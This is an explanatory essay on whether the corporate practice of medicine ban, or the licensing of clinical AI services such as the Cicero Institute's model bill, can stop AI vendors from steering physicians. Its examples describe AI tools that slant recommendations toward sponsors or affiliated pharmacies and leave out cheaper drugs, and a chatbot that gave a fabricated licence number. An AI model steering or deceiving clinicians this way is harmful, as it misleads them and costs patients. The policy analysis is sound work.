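# Keeping AI vendors' commercial interests out of professional judgment: what the bans on corporate medicine can teach

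## What the corporate practice ban is and where AI vendors come in

In most US states, a company without a medical licence may not practise medicine, employ physicians to practise it, or control the decisions they make about patients. Lawyers call this body of state law the corporate practice of medicine (CPOM) doctrine, and a plainer name is the "corporate practice ban". Judges and legislators developed most of it in the first half of the twentieth century to address companies that hired doctors and then told them how to treat patients. Physicians now also take advice from software, and its vendors may profit from what physicians choose. Can a rule made to keep companies from directing physicians also keep AI vendors from steering them?

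An AI vendor is a company that develops or supplies AI systems used by licensed professionals in their work. Steering means shaping a professional's choices toward what pays the vendor or its sponsors rather than what serves the patient or client. For example, a reference tool might list a sponsor's drug above an equally good and cheaper rival. People who take this danger seriously disagree about the remedy. Some would extend the ban to vendors, while others would license the AI service itself and bind its owner directly. Still others would regulate payments and products rather than who controls the practice. The same question arises for lawyers and accountants, whose professions have their own limits on outside control.

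### Who may own, and who may decide

The ban grew out of licensing. Practising medicine means, roughly, diagnosing and treating patients, and every state reserves that work for people who hold a personal licence, which the state can revoke. The Source on Healthcare's *The Corporate Practice of Medicine* (2025) traces the ban to the medical practice acts of the early 1900s, which required a licence to practise. In California, according to the Medical Board of California's *Enforcement Actions re Unlicensed Corporate Practice of Medicine* (2011), one section of the state code forbids anyone to practise without a valid certificate, and another says corporations have "no professional rights, privileges or powers". Testimony to the Maryland General Assembly in 2026 likewise stated that "only individuals can practice medicine".

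The ban rests on the view, held in many states, that a company practises medicine without a licence when it employs a physician and sells the physician's treatment to patients. Lawyers call such a company a lay entity, meaning any company or person without a licence in the profession concerned. In medicine, private equity funds, software companies and law firms are all lay entities.

The ban's ownership rule bars lay entities from owning medical practices or employing physicians. Its control rule bars them from making or dictating clinical decisions, whoever owns the practice. An AI vendor seldom owns a practice or employs its physicians, so the ownership rule rarely applies, and any use of the ban against vendors has to rest mainly on the control rule.

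Applying the control rule means separating clinical decisions from business ones. *Navigating the California Corporate Practice of Medicine "CPM" Prohibition*, a guide by the law firm Snell & Wilmer, describes how California does this. The medical board lets only physicians decide matters such as which diagnostic tests suit a condition and when a patient needs a specialist, and leaves business decisions to the company. Software is hard to sort this way because a program that suggests diagnostic tests influences a decision reserved to the physician, but a hospital's purchasing department may well have chosen the program.

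States do let physicians practise through a professional corporation. In states with a ban, licensed professionals must own all or most of such a company. In California, according to the law firm Nelson Hardiman, physicians must hold at least 51% of a medical professional corporation, and only certain other licensed health workers may hold the rest.

Lay investors usually get involved in a practice through a management company (in legal writing, a management services organization, or MSO), a lay entity that sells it billing, staffing, premises, finance or other services. Formally, the physicians own the practice and make the clinical decisions, while the management company runs the office under contract. DLA Piper's *Corporate practice of medicine enforcement* (2026), a law firm's client briefing, calls the model widely accepted even in states that actively enforce the ban. But Rooke-Ley,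 Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *The Corporate Backdoor to Medicine*, describe how the contracts can put the management company in charge of the physicians, especially in friendly physician arrangements, where the physician who owns the practice on paper answers to the management company. The investor then has de facto control, meaning the power to decide how the practice is run regardless of who legally owns it.

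### The worry about divided loyalty

The classic statement of the ban's purpose comes from a case about dentists, *Dr. Allison, Dentist, Inc. v. Allison* (1935), which Fuse Brown's *State Efforts to Rein in Corporate Medicine* quotes at length. The Illinois Supreme Court reasoned that clinicians under lay management owe their first allegiance to their employer and "cannot give the patient anything better than a secondary or divided loyalty". It added that a corporation cannot feel the kind of loyalty to patients that would lead it to give up profit for their sake. Physicians, by contrast, have a duty of loyalty, which legally requires them to put their patients' interests ahead of their own.

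An opinion of the California Attorney General collects similar language from that state's courts. The courts wanted to protect the public from "commercial exploitation" of medicine, and thought it wrong for a "middleman" to step in for profit between a professional and the public. "Middleman" covers more than employers, so someone worried about AI vendors might want to apply it to them.

The history shows somewhat more self-interest than the judgments do. In *Medical, Inc.*, a law review feature on Pennsylvania's version of the ban, Boss recounts that physicians of the period faced competition from unlicensed healers and for-profit medical service companies, and that the American Medical Association (AMA), the national physicians' association, lobbied hard against corporate control. The companies threatened the profession's standing as well as patients' safety, so the rule protected physicians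 too. That doesn't make the divided-loyalty argument wrong, but it is a reason to ask for evidence that the ban protects patients as intended.

### Where the rule comes from, and how many states have it

The ban comes from the states, not federal law. DLA Piper describes a patchwork of state statutes, regulations, court decisions, attorney general opinions and licensing board guidance, and the mix varies by state.

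Pennsylvania's ban began in 1938, when the state's Supreme Court held in *Neill v. Gimbel Brothers* that a corporation could not control the professional judgment of optometrists. According to Boss, the court extended the principle to physicians in 1948 and to dentists in 1953, and the legislature wrote it into statute only in 1985. California relies mainly on statutes, which its courts and attorney general interpret. In North Carolina, much of the explanation comes from the North Carolina Medical Board. Its *On the podcast* (2026) tells physicians that state law requires medical practices to be owned by the board's licensees, and that the board regularly investigates doctors who help non-physicians run one.

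Boards also borrow from each other. On 2 May 2026 their national association, the Federation of State Medical Boards, approved a report on outside influence over clinical decisions. According to Hooper Lundy's *FSMB Sharpens Regulator Focus on Corporate Influence and Oversight of Clinical Decision Making*, the report urges boards in states with a ban to work with attorneys general on stronger enforcement, but it is model guidance that no state has to adopt.

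For AI, it matters which of these sources a state relies on. According to the testimony to the Maryland General Assembly, the state's medical board disciplines individual licensees and has no jurisdiction over corporations. Such a board could discipline a physician for relying on a compromised tool but could not act against the company that made it.

Recent counts of the states with a ban mostly fall between 30 and 33. The newest, "over thirty", comes from a press release of 16 September 2026 by the Office of Senator Jeff Merkley, *Warren, Hoyle, Wyden, Merkley, Ocasio-Cortez, Subramanyam Introduce Bill*. In 2025, The Source on Healthcare counted 33 states that read their licensing laws as stopping ordinary corporations from employing physicians. *Corporate Practice of Medicine Doctrine* (Wilmot, Scott and Rosenfeld, 2023) gives the same number. The advocacy group United States of Care (2026)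 found more than a dozen states with no such protection, which is consistent with 33. Nelson Hardiman's *Is Private Equity in Healthcare on Trial?* gives a lower figure of about half the states.

Counts of states with a ban differ partly because sources define the ban differently. Florida has no general ban for medicine but does forbid the corporate practice of dentistry and optometry (The Health Law Firm, 2023), so whether it is counted depends on whether the list covers only medicine. Enforcement also varies. Wilmot and colleagues name California, Texas, New York and North Carolina as states with robust enforcement and describe activity elsewhere as possibly dormant, and a lawyer may reasonably hesitate to count a rule that nobody has applied in decades. Exceptions differ as well, with some states letting nonprofits or health maintenance organizations (insurers that also provide care) employ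 physicians. The total has not changed much since the middle of the last century, by which time, according to Fuse Brown, roughly two-thirds of states had some version of the ban.

Congress may yet pass a federal ban, though probably not soon. The Stop Corporate Takeovers of Physicians Act, announced in a press release from Merkley's office, would create the first one. Legal 500's *Proposed Federal Legislation Would Significantly Expand Corporate Practice Of Medicine Restrictions Nationwide* (2026) reports that the sponsors, all Democrats, modelled the bill largely on a recent Oregon law, and that the bill faces substantial political and legal obstacles.

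### How an AI vendor meets a professional

AI vendors offer physicians several kinds of product. A literature assistant takes a clinical question in ordinary language and returns a summary of the research, usually with references. Diagnostic software marks what looks abnormal on scans or slides. Chambers' *Healthcare AI 2026* (2026), a legal guide, reports that the US Food and Drug Administration has authorised more than 1,250 medical devices that use AI, and that about three-quarters have historically been in radiology.

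Decision support is software that gives a professional information or recommendations about a particular patient or client. In a hospital it typically runs inside the electronic health record, where it warns of drug interactions, flags patients at risk and suggests protocols. Some systems also prepare an order for a test, a drug or a referral, which the physician then signs or rejects. Note-writing tools listen to the consultation and draft the note. Their drafts affect what the next clinician reads and what the practice bills, so their role is not purely clerical.

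Lawyers use vendors' products in much the same way. A legal research tool answers a question by citing and summarizing cases and statutes, and a drafting tool proposes contract clauses or a first version of a brief. In each case, the vendor's system produces something and a licensed person decides whether to rely on it.

The best recent figures on physicians come from the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), which surveyed 1,692 physicians in January and February. It found that 72% had at least one AI application in their practice, up from 48% in 2024 and 38% in 2023. Chambers repeats the headline figure of 81% as the share who use AI tools professionally, but that overstates use because it includes the 9% who were uncertain what their practice offered. The physicians chose to take part and reported their own use, so enthusiasts may be slightly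 overrepresented.

| What physicians use AI for in practice | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of medical research and standards of care | 13% | 39% |
| Discharge instructions, care plans, progress notes | 20% | 30% |
| Billing codes, medical charts, visit notes | 21% | 28% |
| Chart summaries | 12% | 28% |
| Draft replies to patients' messages | 9% | 19% |
| Translation | 14% | 18% |
| Help with diagnosis | 12% | 17% |

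Most of these uses are paperwork. The exception is the top row, which tripled in two years. Physicians are turning to AI for summaries of research, and a vendor with something to sell would have good reason to care about what those summaries include. Only 23% of the survey's respondents owned any part of their practice. When it came to adopting AI, 55% wanted their employer or practice to consult them, and another 30% wanted responsibility for the decision. Many physicians therefore use AI tools that someone else bought.

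Vendors have to earn money from all this. US digital health start-ups raised roughly $14.2 billion in 2025, by Chambers' figures, and companies focused on AI took about 54% of it. The main sources of income are these:

- Subscriptions: a hospital, a firm or an individual professional pays a regular fee for access.
- Advertising: a drug maker or other sponsor pays to appear beside the answers, and the professional may pay nothing.
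- A share of revenue: the vendor takes a percentage of what the practice bills or collects.
- Affiliated products: the vendor or its parent company also sells tests, drugs, devices or services that the software may bring up.
- Data: the vendor sells what it gathers from queries and records, or uses it to build other products.

Many vendors could combine several of these. Whether any of them actually changes what professionals decide is a question for evidence.

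The ban is an uncertain fit for AI vendors because their power differs from that of an owner, who can give orders. DLA Piper's summary of recent California cases lists the powers that regulators there look for: hiring and firing, setting pay, scheduling, reviewing performance, and replacing the physician who owns the practice. The state's attorney general argues that the right to replace the physician amounts to control even if the company never uses it, because a physician who can lose the practice at any moment will avoid offending the company.

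An AI vendor cannot dismiss a physician or cut anyone's salary, and a physician who dislikes its recommendation can ignore it. But a physician who receives an order at least recognises it as one, and can refuse it, complain to the medical board or resign. Suppose instead that a physician asks an AI literature assistant about treatments for a patient with newly diagnosed arthritis, and the answer leaves out the cheapest suitable drug. The physician has received no order to refuse. The judges of 1935 were worried about doctors with divided loyalties, but this physician may be entirely loyal to the patient and still prescribe what suits the vendor's sponsor, with no reason to suspect the omission.

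Regulators have begun to look at the gap. The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) has set up a workgroup on AI to evaluate, among other things, business models that involve AI, decision support, and AI tools embedded in health systems' workflows. The FSMB's May report on corporate influence is mainly about employers and insurers, but a passage quoted by Hooper Lundy already assigns responsibility to organisations that "otherwise influence clinical care". Read literally, those words cover an AI vendor.

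## The case for extending the ban to AI vendors

Supporters of extending the ban argue that a company that answers to investors should not have power over decisions that a physician owes to a patient, a principle the Illinois judges of 1935 would have recognised. They add that it makes no difference how the company exercises that power.

Suppose the owner of a company that manages a medical practice also owns a laboratory and wants the practice's physicians to order more of the laboratory's tests. The company could write a quota into their contracts, which a state with a strict ban would probably treat as unlawful control. It could also preselect those tests in the ordering software. Either way, patients get tests they don't need and the owner collects the money. If the law bans only the quota, companies will use the software. An AI vendor can set the same defaults in the product it sells.

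### The argument step by step

Few people, if any, have published the whole argument for vendors. Put together from its parts, it runs like this:

1. A medical licence binds only the person who holds it.
2. The vendor owes the patient no professional duty, while it does owe its investors a return.
3. Commercial influence on a clinical decision is very hard to see in any single case.
4. The law should therefore stop vendors from holding the power at all, instead of waiting for proof that one has misused it.

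A physician who takes money to prescribe a drug can lose their licence, but a vendor paid to rank that drug first has no licence to revoke. Regulators have so far left the burden on the physician. The FSMB's April 2024 guidance made the physician "ultimately responsible for the use of AI" (quoted in Samuels, *AI Is Creeping Into Every Aspect of Our Lives*, Petrie-Flom Center, Harvard Law School, 2025). This stops physicians from blaming the software, but it also makes them answerable for vendors' commercial choices that they may have no way of discovering.

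In July 2026, eleven organisations, including the consumer group Public Citizen, wrote, "No AI system assumes professional ethical duties" (Public Citizen, *Group Sign on Letter to the Federation of State Medical Boards*, 2026). They complained that clinicians carry professional liability while AI health companies try to avoid anything equivalent.

An opponent could point out that a patient hurt by faulty software may be able to sue its maker, but that liability is much narrower than a duty of loyalty. It is also unsettled. Brown and Grimm (2025), in the legal guide *Healthcare AI 2025*, call it an open question whether courts will apply product liability or malpractice law to AI. Suppose two drugs work equally well and the software always lists the sponsor's more expensive one first. The product has no obvious fault and nobody is injured, but someone pays more than necessary and the vendor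 has put its sponsor ahead of the patient.

A vendor's influence on prescribing is hard to detect in single cases. Suppose 1,000 patients have the same condition and two drugs suit them equally well. Without an AI tool, physicians prescribe each drug to 500 patients. With a tool that slightly favours the sponsor's drug, they prescribe that drug to 600. The vendor has changed the treatment of 100 people, but nobody can identify any of them. The standard in a malpractice claim is what a reasonably competent physician would have done, and all 600 prescriptions meet it. A medical board reviewing one physician's charts would find nothing wrong either.

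This step is weaker when someone can see the totals. A regulator with prescribing data from before and after the tool arrived might well notice the extra hundred, as might a researcher who could run the tool with and without the sponsorship. The strength of the argument therefore depends largely on whether outsiders can get the records. Public Citizen and its co-signatories asked medical boards to require records of what information the system relied on, what it recommended and how the clinician responded. If boards had these records for every consultation and the staff to analyse them, the case for forbidding the power outright would be much weaker.

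The last step relies on a familiar legal technique, a rule fixed in advance. A US federal judge who owns any shares in a company must generally step aside from its cases, and nobody has to show that the shares would have swayed the ruling. The ban can work the same way. According to AMA's *Private equity firing wrongly crossed into practicing medicine*, a California court has reasoned about removal rights much as the state's attorney general does. It held that a private equity firm's contractual right to remove a practice's owner gave the firm "undue control over the doctor" and broke the law merely by existing.

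Under that reasoning, a rule for vendors would not require proof that anyone slanted a recommendation. It would be enough that the vendor could slant one and stood to gain. The rule would cover honest vendors as well as dishonest ones, and supporters have to accept that. They also have to say exactly which power they mean, which is easier to do for a removal clause than for software.

An extended ban could divide the work much as it is now divided between management companies and physicians. A lay vendor could build and sell the software, but physicians with no stake in its sales would have the final say over its clinical content, including the evidence it draws on, the order in which it lists treatments, and the boxes it ticks by default. The defaults matter because, when every physician in a hospital sees them, they are effectively clinical policy.

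A vendor might respond by hiring a compliant physician to approve whatever the sales department wants. The FSMB's May 2026 report on oversight of clinical decision making, described by Hooper Lundy, addresses a similar problem with physicians who own practices in name only. It lists signs that a physician's ownership is real, including a licence in the state, active involvement in clinical decisions or in running the practice, and ultimate authority over matters such as clinical policies and hiring. A state could apply similar tests to the physicians who approve a vendor's content.

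### Who would apply the ban to AI

For about 25 years, lawyers have proposed extending the ban to new technology. *Bringing Order to Cybermedicine* (Monnich, 2001) proposes using it to regulate online medicine. *Corporate Practice of Medicine Statutes in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Eiselein and Mullis, 2021), published in a magazine for health lawyers, discusses AI. *Who Is Practicing Medicine?* (Gottfried and Sharon Rosenstein, 2025), in the Nova Law Review, discusses telehealth, AI and the ban together.

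Samuels, then a student of law and public health, made one of the more explicit recommendations, suggesting that states may "revive" the ban to limit the use of AI without direct supervision by a clinician, though legislators did not write these laws with AI in mind. Samuels ended the post by urging states to use the ban and their licensing laws to restrict AI that acts as an autonomous physician, or at least to require it to meet standards of education and training. Samuels was concerned about treatment with no physician in charge. A sponsored reference tool does not raise that problem, because a licensed physician reads the answer and writes the prescription.

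California's officials have come closest to adopting the idea. The state's attorney general issued two legal advisories on AI. According to *California AG Issues Two AI Legal Advisories*, a briefing by the law firm McDermott, using AI to make decisions about patients' treatment, or to override a provider's view of what a patient needs, may violate the ban. Brown and Grimm, of the law firm ArentFox Schiff, describe AI as now "grafted onto" California's rules.

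The attorney general's office accepts that a company can break the ban by using software, which supports the claim that the means of control make no difference. But its wording covers software that replaces or overrides a physician's decision, and a tool that nudges the physician does neither. McDermott treats the ban's application to AI as unsettled and asks how far healthcare entities may rely on AI, a question that concerns the hospital or insurer using the system more than the company that built it.

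When states and campaigners have challenged AI companies directly, they have tended to use the simpler law against practising medicine without a licence. Pennsylvania is seeking a court order against a company whose chatbot offered an investigator a mental health assessment and supplied a fabricated state licence number, according to Troutman Pepper Locke (2026). Public Citizen's letter relies on the same law to oppose systems that renew prescriptions, such as one being piloted in Utah. Both object to software doing a physician's work, which prosecutors can challenge without the corporate practice ban. They might need that ban, or something like it, where a physician still makes the decisions but the vendor influences them.

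Samuels, Brown and Grimm, and McDermott all connect the ban to AI, but none of them argues, as an extension to vendors would require, that a vendor violates the ban by selling a commercially slanted tool to a physician who remains in charge.

### The 2026 policies on corporate control

The people who worry most about commercial pressure on physicians have mostly focused on investors. The California Attorney General's court brief on the ban, for instance, deals with private equity, hedge funds and management companies. Two national bodies adopted major policies on corporate influence in 2026 and could have included AI vendors in them.

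The FSMB's report came out of a two-year study of outside influence on clinical judgment. It focused on corporate ownership, restrictive employment terms and utilization review, in which insurers check whether a treatment is necessary. The examples of improper interference are actions by an employer or insurer: retaliating against a physician who acts in a patient's interest, ordering a discharge too early, forbidding referrals, or setting patient quotas that leave too little time for adequate care. Hooper Lundy's account of the report doesn't mention AI or software.

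Supporters of an extension can still borrow from the FSMB report. The FSMB wants enforcement to target the entities and individuals who set up and enforce improper arrangements, and to place less of the blame on employed physicians. It also asks boards to consider whether management companies should have to register. Both ideas would be fairly easy to apply to vendors. The FSMB itself chose to address AI separately. Seventeen days after approving the report, it announced a workgroup on AI, with particular emphasis on tools that perform clinical functions with little or no direct supervision by a physician.

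The AMA's delegates did something similar in June. The AMA's *Final Report of Reference Committee B* (2026), a preliminary record of the meeting, contains two adopted texts on corporate practice, neither of which mentions AI or software. One commits the AMA to support a federal law against lay entities "interfering with, controlling, or otherwise directing" a physician's independent professional judgment. It names insurers and private equity firms but adds "including but not limited to", so a court could read a law with that wording to cover an AI vendor. It is less clear whether a pre-ticked box would count as directing a physician's judgment.

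The other text, Resolution 241, fits vendors less well. It opposes friendly physician arrangements and any contract that gives an unlicensed entity direct or de facto control of a practice. It also opposes undue influence on clinical decisions by outsiders, but only when they exert it through governance authority or management control "within a professional medical entity". A software supplier normally has neither. The committee handling the resolution had recommended further study because it feared restricting arrangements that work well and preserve physicians' autonomy, but the delegates adopted the resolution anyway. In its press release, the AMA linked the change to growing concern about private equity and similar corporate arrangements.

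The delegates took up AI as a separate item at the same meeting. They called for laws requiring that autonomous and semi-autonomous tools work within a physician-led team, at the direction of the treating physician, and with auditable evidence that they are safe and effective. Their list has no condition on how the vendor makes money, though it does require compliance with the AMA's existing AI policy. A sponsored tool could fully meet the requirement that a physician direct it, even if that physician didn't know about the sponsor's influence.

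### Is a vendor any different from a textbook publisher?

The most obvious objection to extending the ban is that an AI vendor is only a supplier, like a textbook publisher. Textbook publishers are usually lay companies too, and some answer to shareholders. Their editors choose which treatments to include, and physicians act on those choices, yet nobody accuses the publishers of practising medicine. Medical journals also carry drug advertisements. If influence alone broke the ban, publishers, journals and makers of laboratory equipment would all be violating it.

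Lawmakers have reasoned this way about software before. The 21st Century Cures Act, a federal law of 2016, dealt in part with decision support. Bradley Merrill Thompson, a lawyer at Epstein Becker Green, told Law360 in 2024 that Congress saw no need to regulate software that analysed a patient's information and made a recommendation, because the decision was still firmly the physician's.

The supporters' best reply is that supplying information is not control, but some AI products do more than supply information. Every buyer of a textbook gets the same text, which rivals and reviewers can check and criticize, and it stays the same until the next edition. An AI system can give two physicians different answers, each about a particular patient and at the moment of ordering treatment, and the vendor can change those answers overnight without either physician noticing. Some systems also prepare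 the order, and a medical board would question a management company whose employee stood beside the physician handing over completed order forms.

Physicians also usually choose their own textbooks, but many use software that a hospital bought for them. Being allowed to ignore a recommendation helps physicians less if they have to click past it many times a day.

The reply works best for software that recommends treatment for a particular patient or prepares orders. It works less well for literature assistants, which are closer to textbooks, and summaries of research were the most common use in the AMA's survey of physicians. An extended ban limited to software that prepares orders would not cover the case of the arthritis patient whose physician never saw the cheapest drug. Supporters could instead cover any product whose answers outsiders cannot inspect. That would include literature assistants,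 but also ordinary search engines, which physicians use too and which few people would want a medical board to supervise.

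## The case for licensing the AI service and binding its owner directly

Supporters of extending the ban complain that an AI vendor has no licence to revoke, but other reformers would give it one. The company could own, run and profit from a clinical service, provided it held a licence in its own name, owed patients duties like a physician's, and opened its records to a regulator with the power to close it. Unlike the ban, which tries to keep investors away from clinical decisions, licensing would let them take part and regulate their conduct.

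The most detailed plan of this kind is *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), the Cicero Institute's model bill for state legislatures. Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir, founded the institute. It published version 2.0 on 17 August and version 2.1 on 25 September. The physician Azra Bihorac reviewed version 2.1 in Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026), which describes the same licence, deadlines and limits on regulators as version 2.0.

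The institute bases its argument on access to care. Rural hospitals are closing, specialists are scarce, and delay harms patients today. The institute argues that AI will enter healthcare whatever legislators do, so a state can only choose whether it does so inside or outside the regulated system. In a web summary also called *The AI Clinical Services Act*, the institute adds that consumer health apps now reach patients with no oversight and leave them no recourse after a mistake. That is an overstatement, because an injured patient may be able to sue the app's maker, though there is no licensing board to complain to.

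### A licence for the company

Version 2.0 creates a new type of healthcare provider, the "AI Augmented & Autonomous Service Provider", a company that the state licenses to deliver clinical services through AI. It starts on a provisional licence, normally for two years, during which the state can limit it to certain counties, conditions or numbers of patients. To earn a full licence, it must show that its service performs at least as well as a reasonably careful human clinician in the same specialty.

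The company must also carry malpractice insurance, post a bond of at least $50,000 and file a plan for closing down that includes handing over all patient records within 72 hours. That plan matters because regulators will hesitate to revoke a licence if doing so strands thousands of patients.

When a licensed service treats a patient who reasonably relies on it, the two have a provider–patient relationship that carries professional duties and civil liability. By enacting this rule, a legislature would settle whether malpractice standards apply to AI, at least for licensed services.

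How much a company owes depends on how much its software does alone. The drafters sort AI into levels of autonomy and attach the licence to the higher ones:

| Level | What the AI does | Licence needed? | Duty of loyalty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informational | Supplies information without suggesting an action | No | No |
| Advisory, for preventive, chronic or non-critical care | Suggests diagnoses or treatments | No | No |
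| Advisory, for critical or urgent care (L1) | The same, where delay is dangerous | Only if it stands in for a clinician's own judgment | No |
| Supervised autonomous (L2) | Acts while a clinician can intervene | Yes, except for preventive care without orders | Yes |
| Fully autonomous (L3) | Diagnoses, treats or prescribes alone | Yes | Yes |

In a state with a corporate practice ban, a lay company could not hold such a licence. Section 8(c) therefore waives the ban, but "solely to the extent necessary" for the company to hold the licence and bill for its AI services. The ban still applies to human care, and the company may not control a licensed clinician's judgment.

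At the supervised level, the waiver and the ban apply to the same consultation. The company runs the software that carries out the treatment plan, while the physician supervising it must remain independent of the company. If the company pays that physician and can replace them, it could recreate the friendly physician arrangement. The drafters leave that problem to the ordinary ban.

### What the company would owe its patients

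Under the conduct rules in Section 6, a company with an L2 or L3 licence "must act solely in the best clinical interest of the patient", which includes looking after the patient's money. The company breaches this duty if it configures its software to favour its own or its affiliates' financial interests over a similar, clinically suitable option that offers the patient better value, coordination or efficiency.

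In 1935 the Illinois judges doubted that a corporation could feel loyalty. The drafters avoid this problem by defining disloyalty partly in terms of how software is configured, which an auditor can in principle check.

The advertising ban forbids a licensed company to put advertisements, sponsored results or other firms' marketing into a consultation, diagnosis or treatment plan. The steering rule covers less visible influence by forbidding the company to use its model's weights or prompts to favour an affiliated pharmacy, specialist or manufacturer, unless the preference rests on verifiable advantages for the patient. Those include lower cost, faster treatment, better outcomes and "enhanced convenience through vertical integration", meaning the convenience of one company owning both the service and, say, the pharmacy.

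The bill doesn't define "affiliated", so a drug maker that pays for a better ranking but has no other tie to the company might fall outside the steering rule. The duty of loyalty would probably still apply to the payment at L2 and L3, since the company would be favouring its own income.

So that these rules can be enforced, companies must keep an unalterable copy of every version of their software for two years, including weights, decision logic and prompts. An investigator could then rerun the version that a particular patient encountered. This provides some of the records that Public Citizen wanted from vendors, but there is a large exception for outside components that the company can't inspect, such as general-purpose language models. A company that builds on another firm's model would keep its own prompts but not the model, and if the model's maker had since changed it, the rerun could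 give a different answer.

The regulator may also compare a company's referrals and prescriptions with those of other providers. If the company recommends an affiliate at a rate "significantly higher" than the regional average, the bill presumes unlawful steering and the company has to prove otherwise. This is the bill's best provision against influence that nobody can see in a single case.

### An audit, worked through

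Suppose a company runs a licensed AI service for people with diabetes and also owns a mail-order pharmacy. The regulator examines 1,000 patients who needed a prescription filled and finds that the service recommended the company's pharmacy to 42% of them, while the regional average for that pharmacy is 30%.

If the service followed the regional rate of 30%, it would be expected to make about 300 recommendations among 1,000 patients. The standard deviation would be √(1,000 × 0.3 × 0.7), or about 14.5, so roughly 95 samples in 100 would contain between 272 and 328 recommendations. The actual figure is 420, more than eight standard deviations above the expected one, and the odds of a gap that large arising by chance are far below one in a trillion. Among only 50 patients, a rate of 42% or more would occur by chance about one time in twenty.

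Ruling out chance doesn't prove a commercial motive. People who use an AI service may live further from a pharmacy, for example, and so have more use for deliveries. Under the presumption, the company has to show this, which is sensible because it holds the data.

The regional average can also hide steering. If the company's own service handled half of the region's cases, an average of 30% would mean everyone else recommended the pharmacy only 18% of the time. The bill lets the regulator choose another benchmark, which it would need to do when one vendor dominates the region.

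If the company's pharmacy charged $40 a month for a drug that a rival sells for $25, the 120 extra patients would together pay $21,600 more a year. The company could still defend itself in several ways.

- **Coordination.** Its pharmacy shares a record system with the AI service, so the service notices when a patient misses a refill.
- **Convenience.** The drug arrives at the patient's door without a phone call.
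- **Disclosure.** The screen stated clearly, next to the recommendation, that the company owns the pharmacy.

The bill lets a company rebut the presumption by showing better coordination, convenience or the lowest cost. Coordination or convenience alone might be enough, because the bill doesn't require all three or rank one above another. Almost any company that owns both a service and a pharmacy can link their records, so the ownership that creates the conflict of interest also gives the company a defence.

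Under section 6(c), a company that discloses its affiliation satisfies the duty of loyalty, even if a human doctor might reasonably have recommended something else. The clause mentions only that duty, so a regulator could argue that the steering rule and the presumption still apply. The company would reply that a recommendation can hardly be both loyal and unlawful, and a court would have to decide.

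The rule does favour the regulator in one respect, because the company has to make its case from the stored copies of its software. If the preference arose inside another firm's language model, the company may have no copy that explains it, and the presumption would stand. A legislature could strengthen the rule by requiring the company to show that the added convenience was worth the added cost to the patient.

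### When the software advises a physician

The audit concerns software that treats patients. The bill would do little for the physician in the earlier example, who asked a literature assistant about arthritis and never saw the cheapest suitable drug. An assistant that only supplies information is always exempt. If it took the patient's details and suggested treatments, it would count as advisory AI, which is also exempt when the condition is chronic, as arthritis is.

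Even in critical care, the bill exempts software that takes no action itself and doesn't replace the clinician's judgment. Under its definitions, a system isn't a clinical AI service merely because it advises a licensed professional who keeps the authority to decide. A vendor that needs no licence faces no advertising ban or steering rule, and doesn't have to store versions or undergo audits. A company with an L1 licence would face those rules but not the duty of loyalty.

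The reasoning resembles that of Congress in 2016, which left much decision support alone because the physician still decided. The exemption also gives vendors a reason to keep a physician in the process. A vendor that earns its money from drug makers can avoid every duty in section 6 by having its software suggest a prescription and leaving a physician to click "approve". Exempt vendors may volunteer for a licence so that insurers can pay them directly, but a vendor whose income comes from sponsors has little reason to.

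The bill already has wording that could close this gap. It defines "materially influence" as having a reasonable likelihood of being relied on to make, change or forgo a decision about a particular patient. The phrase is now used mainly to deny an exemption to administrative software that affects care. If the duties in section 6 applied to any AI product that materially influences a decision, they would cover decision support and arguably literature assistants. As drafted, the bill would do little for most of the physicians in the AMA's survey, who use AI mostly for research summaries and paperwork.

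### Other proposals, and a test in Utah

Licensing clinical AI has support beyond the Cicero Institute. Bressman and colleagues argued for clinical licensure in 2025. *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI* (2026), an article credited to JAMA Network that IOMC reposted, treats the shortage of clinicians and the progress of AI as a single policy question. It argues that the shortage creates urgent demand for systems that make decisions about care without a clinician reviewing each case. This argument supports allowing such systems to practice but doesn't settle how to control their owners.

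Bressman and a colleague, Bergman, discussed their regulatory proposal in an interview with Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania. Bergman wanted the institution that deploys an AI system to carry "real responsibility" for it, including testing it on its own patients. Bergman concluded from the Epic Sepsis Model, a tool that warns of dangerous infections, that a vendor's good results don't guarantee good results elsewhere.

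A hospital is well placed to do this because it chooses the product and can withdraw it. But accuracy tests won't necessarily reveal steering, so the hospital would have to check separately for patterns that favor commercial interests.

Utah is already trying out automated prescription refills, and a July 2026 Associated Press report cited by Nonalgorithmic described doctors as wary of the programme. Software that renewed a prescription with no clinician reviewing the case would be fully autonomous under the Cicero bill, so it would need an L3 licence and owe a duty of loyalty even for a routine renewal.

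Refills are a limited test of commercial influence, however. Someone has already chosen the drug, so a vendor has less room to steer the choice of treatment than with a new prescription, though it might still favour a pharmacy. A good safety record on refills would be weak evidence of how a vendor behaves when it can recommend any treatment.

No state had adopted the Cicero model by November 2026. Legislators in Idaho and Iowa introduced earlier versions that year, but neither passed. The Iowa bill includes the same new provider type and also treats advisory AI as informing a clinician's judgment rather than replacing it. Two failures in one year are weak evidence about the bill's merits, since most bills fail.

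The American Legislative Exchange Council, which circulates model bills among state legislators, has posted the act as *Clinical AI Services Act*, a draft submitted by one of its members. The council's task forces debate and vote on such drafts before any becomes official policy. Bihorac expects more AI licensing bills in the 2027 sessions.

### The AMA's alternative

Organised medicine has mostly opposed the idea of an AI "provider". In March 2026 the AMA received a resolution asking it to write model legislation that would stop the FSMB from enabling independent licences for AI. The resolution cites a story about Doctronic, a start-up that had raised $20 million to offer the public a personal AI doctor. Texas Medical Association policy opposes AI as an independent diagnostic or prescribing tool, according to the association's *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies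 Assert*. Its delegates took that position to the AMA, which led to the June policy on physician-led teams.

On 13 October 2026 the AMA published a framework for agentic AI, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Vaidya (2026), in *AMA releases governance framework for agentic AI in healthcare*, reports that the framework's four questions cover which tasks an AI tool may perform, in which situations, and who answers for what it does. The framework's principle, as Nonalgorithmic reports it, is that an AI system should get clinical authority only when evidence supports it, and keep that authority only while it performs well. The AMA calls this permission "licensure", but a footnote explains that the term covers work in a defined clinical capacity and is "not licensure to practice medicine".

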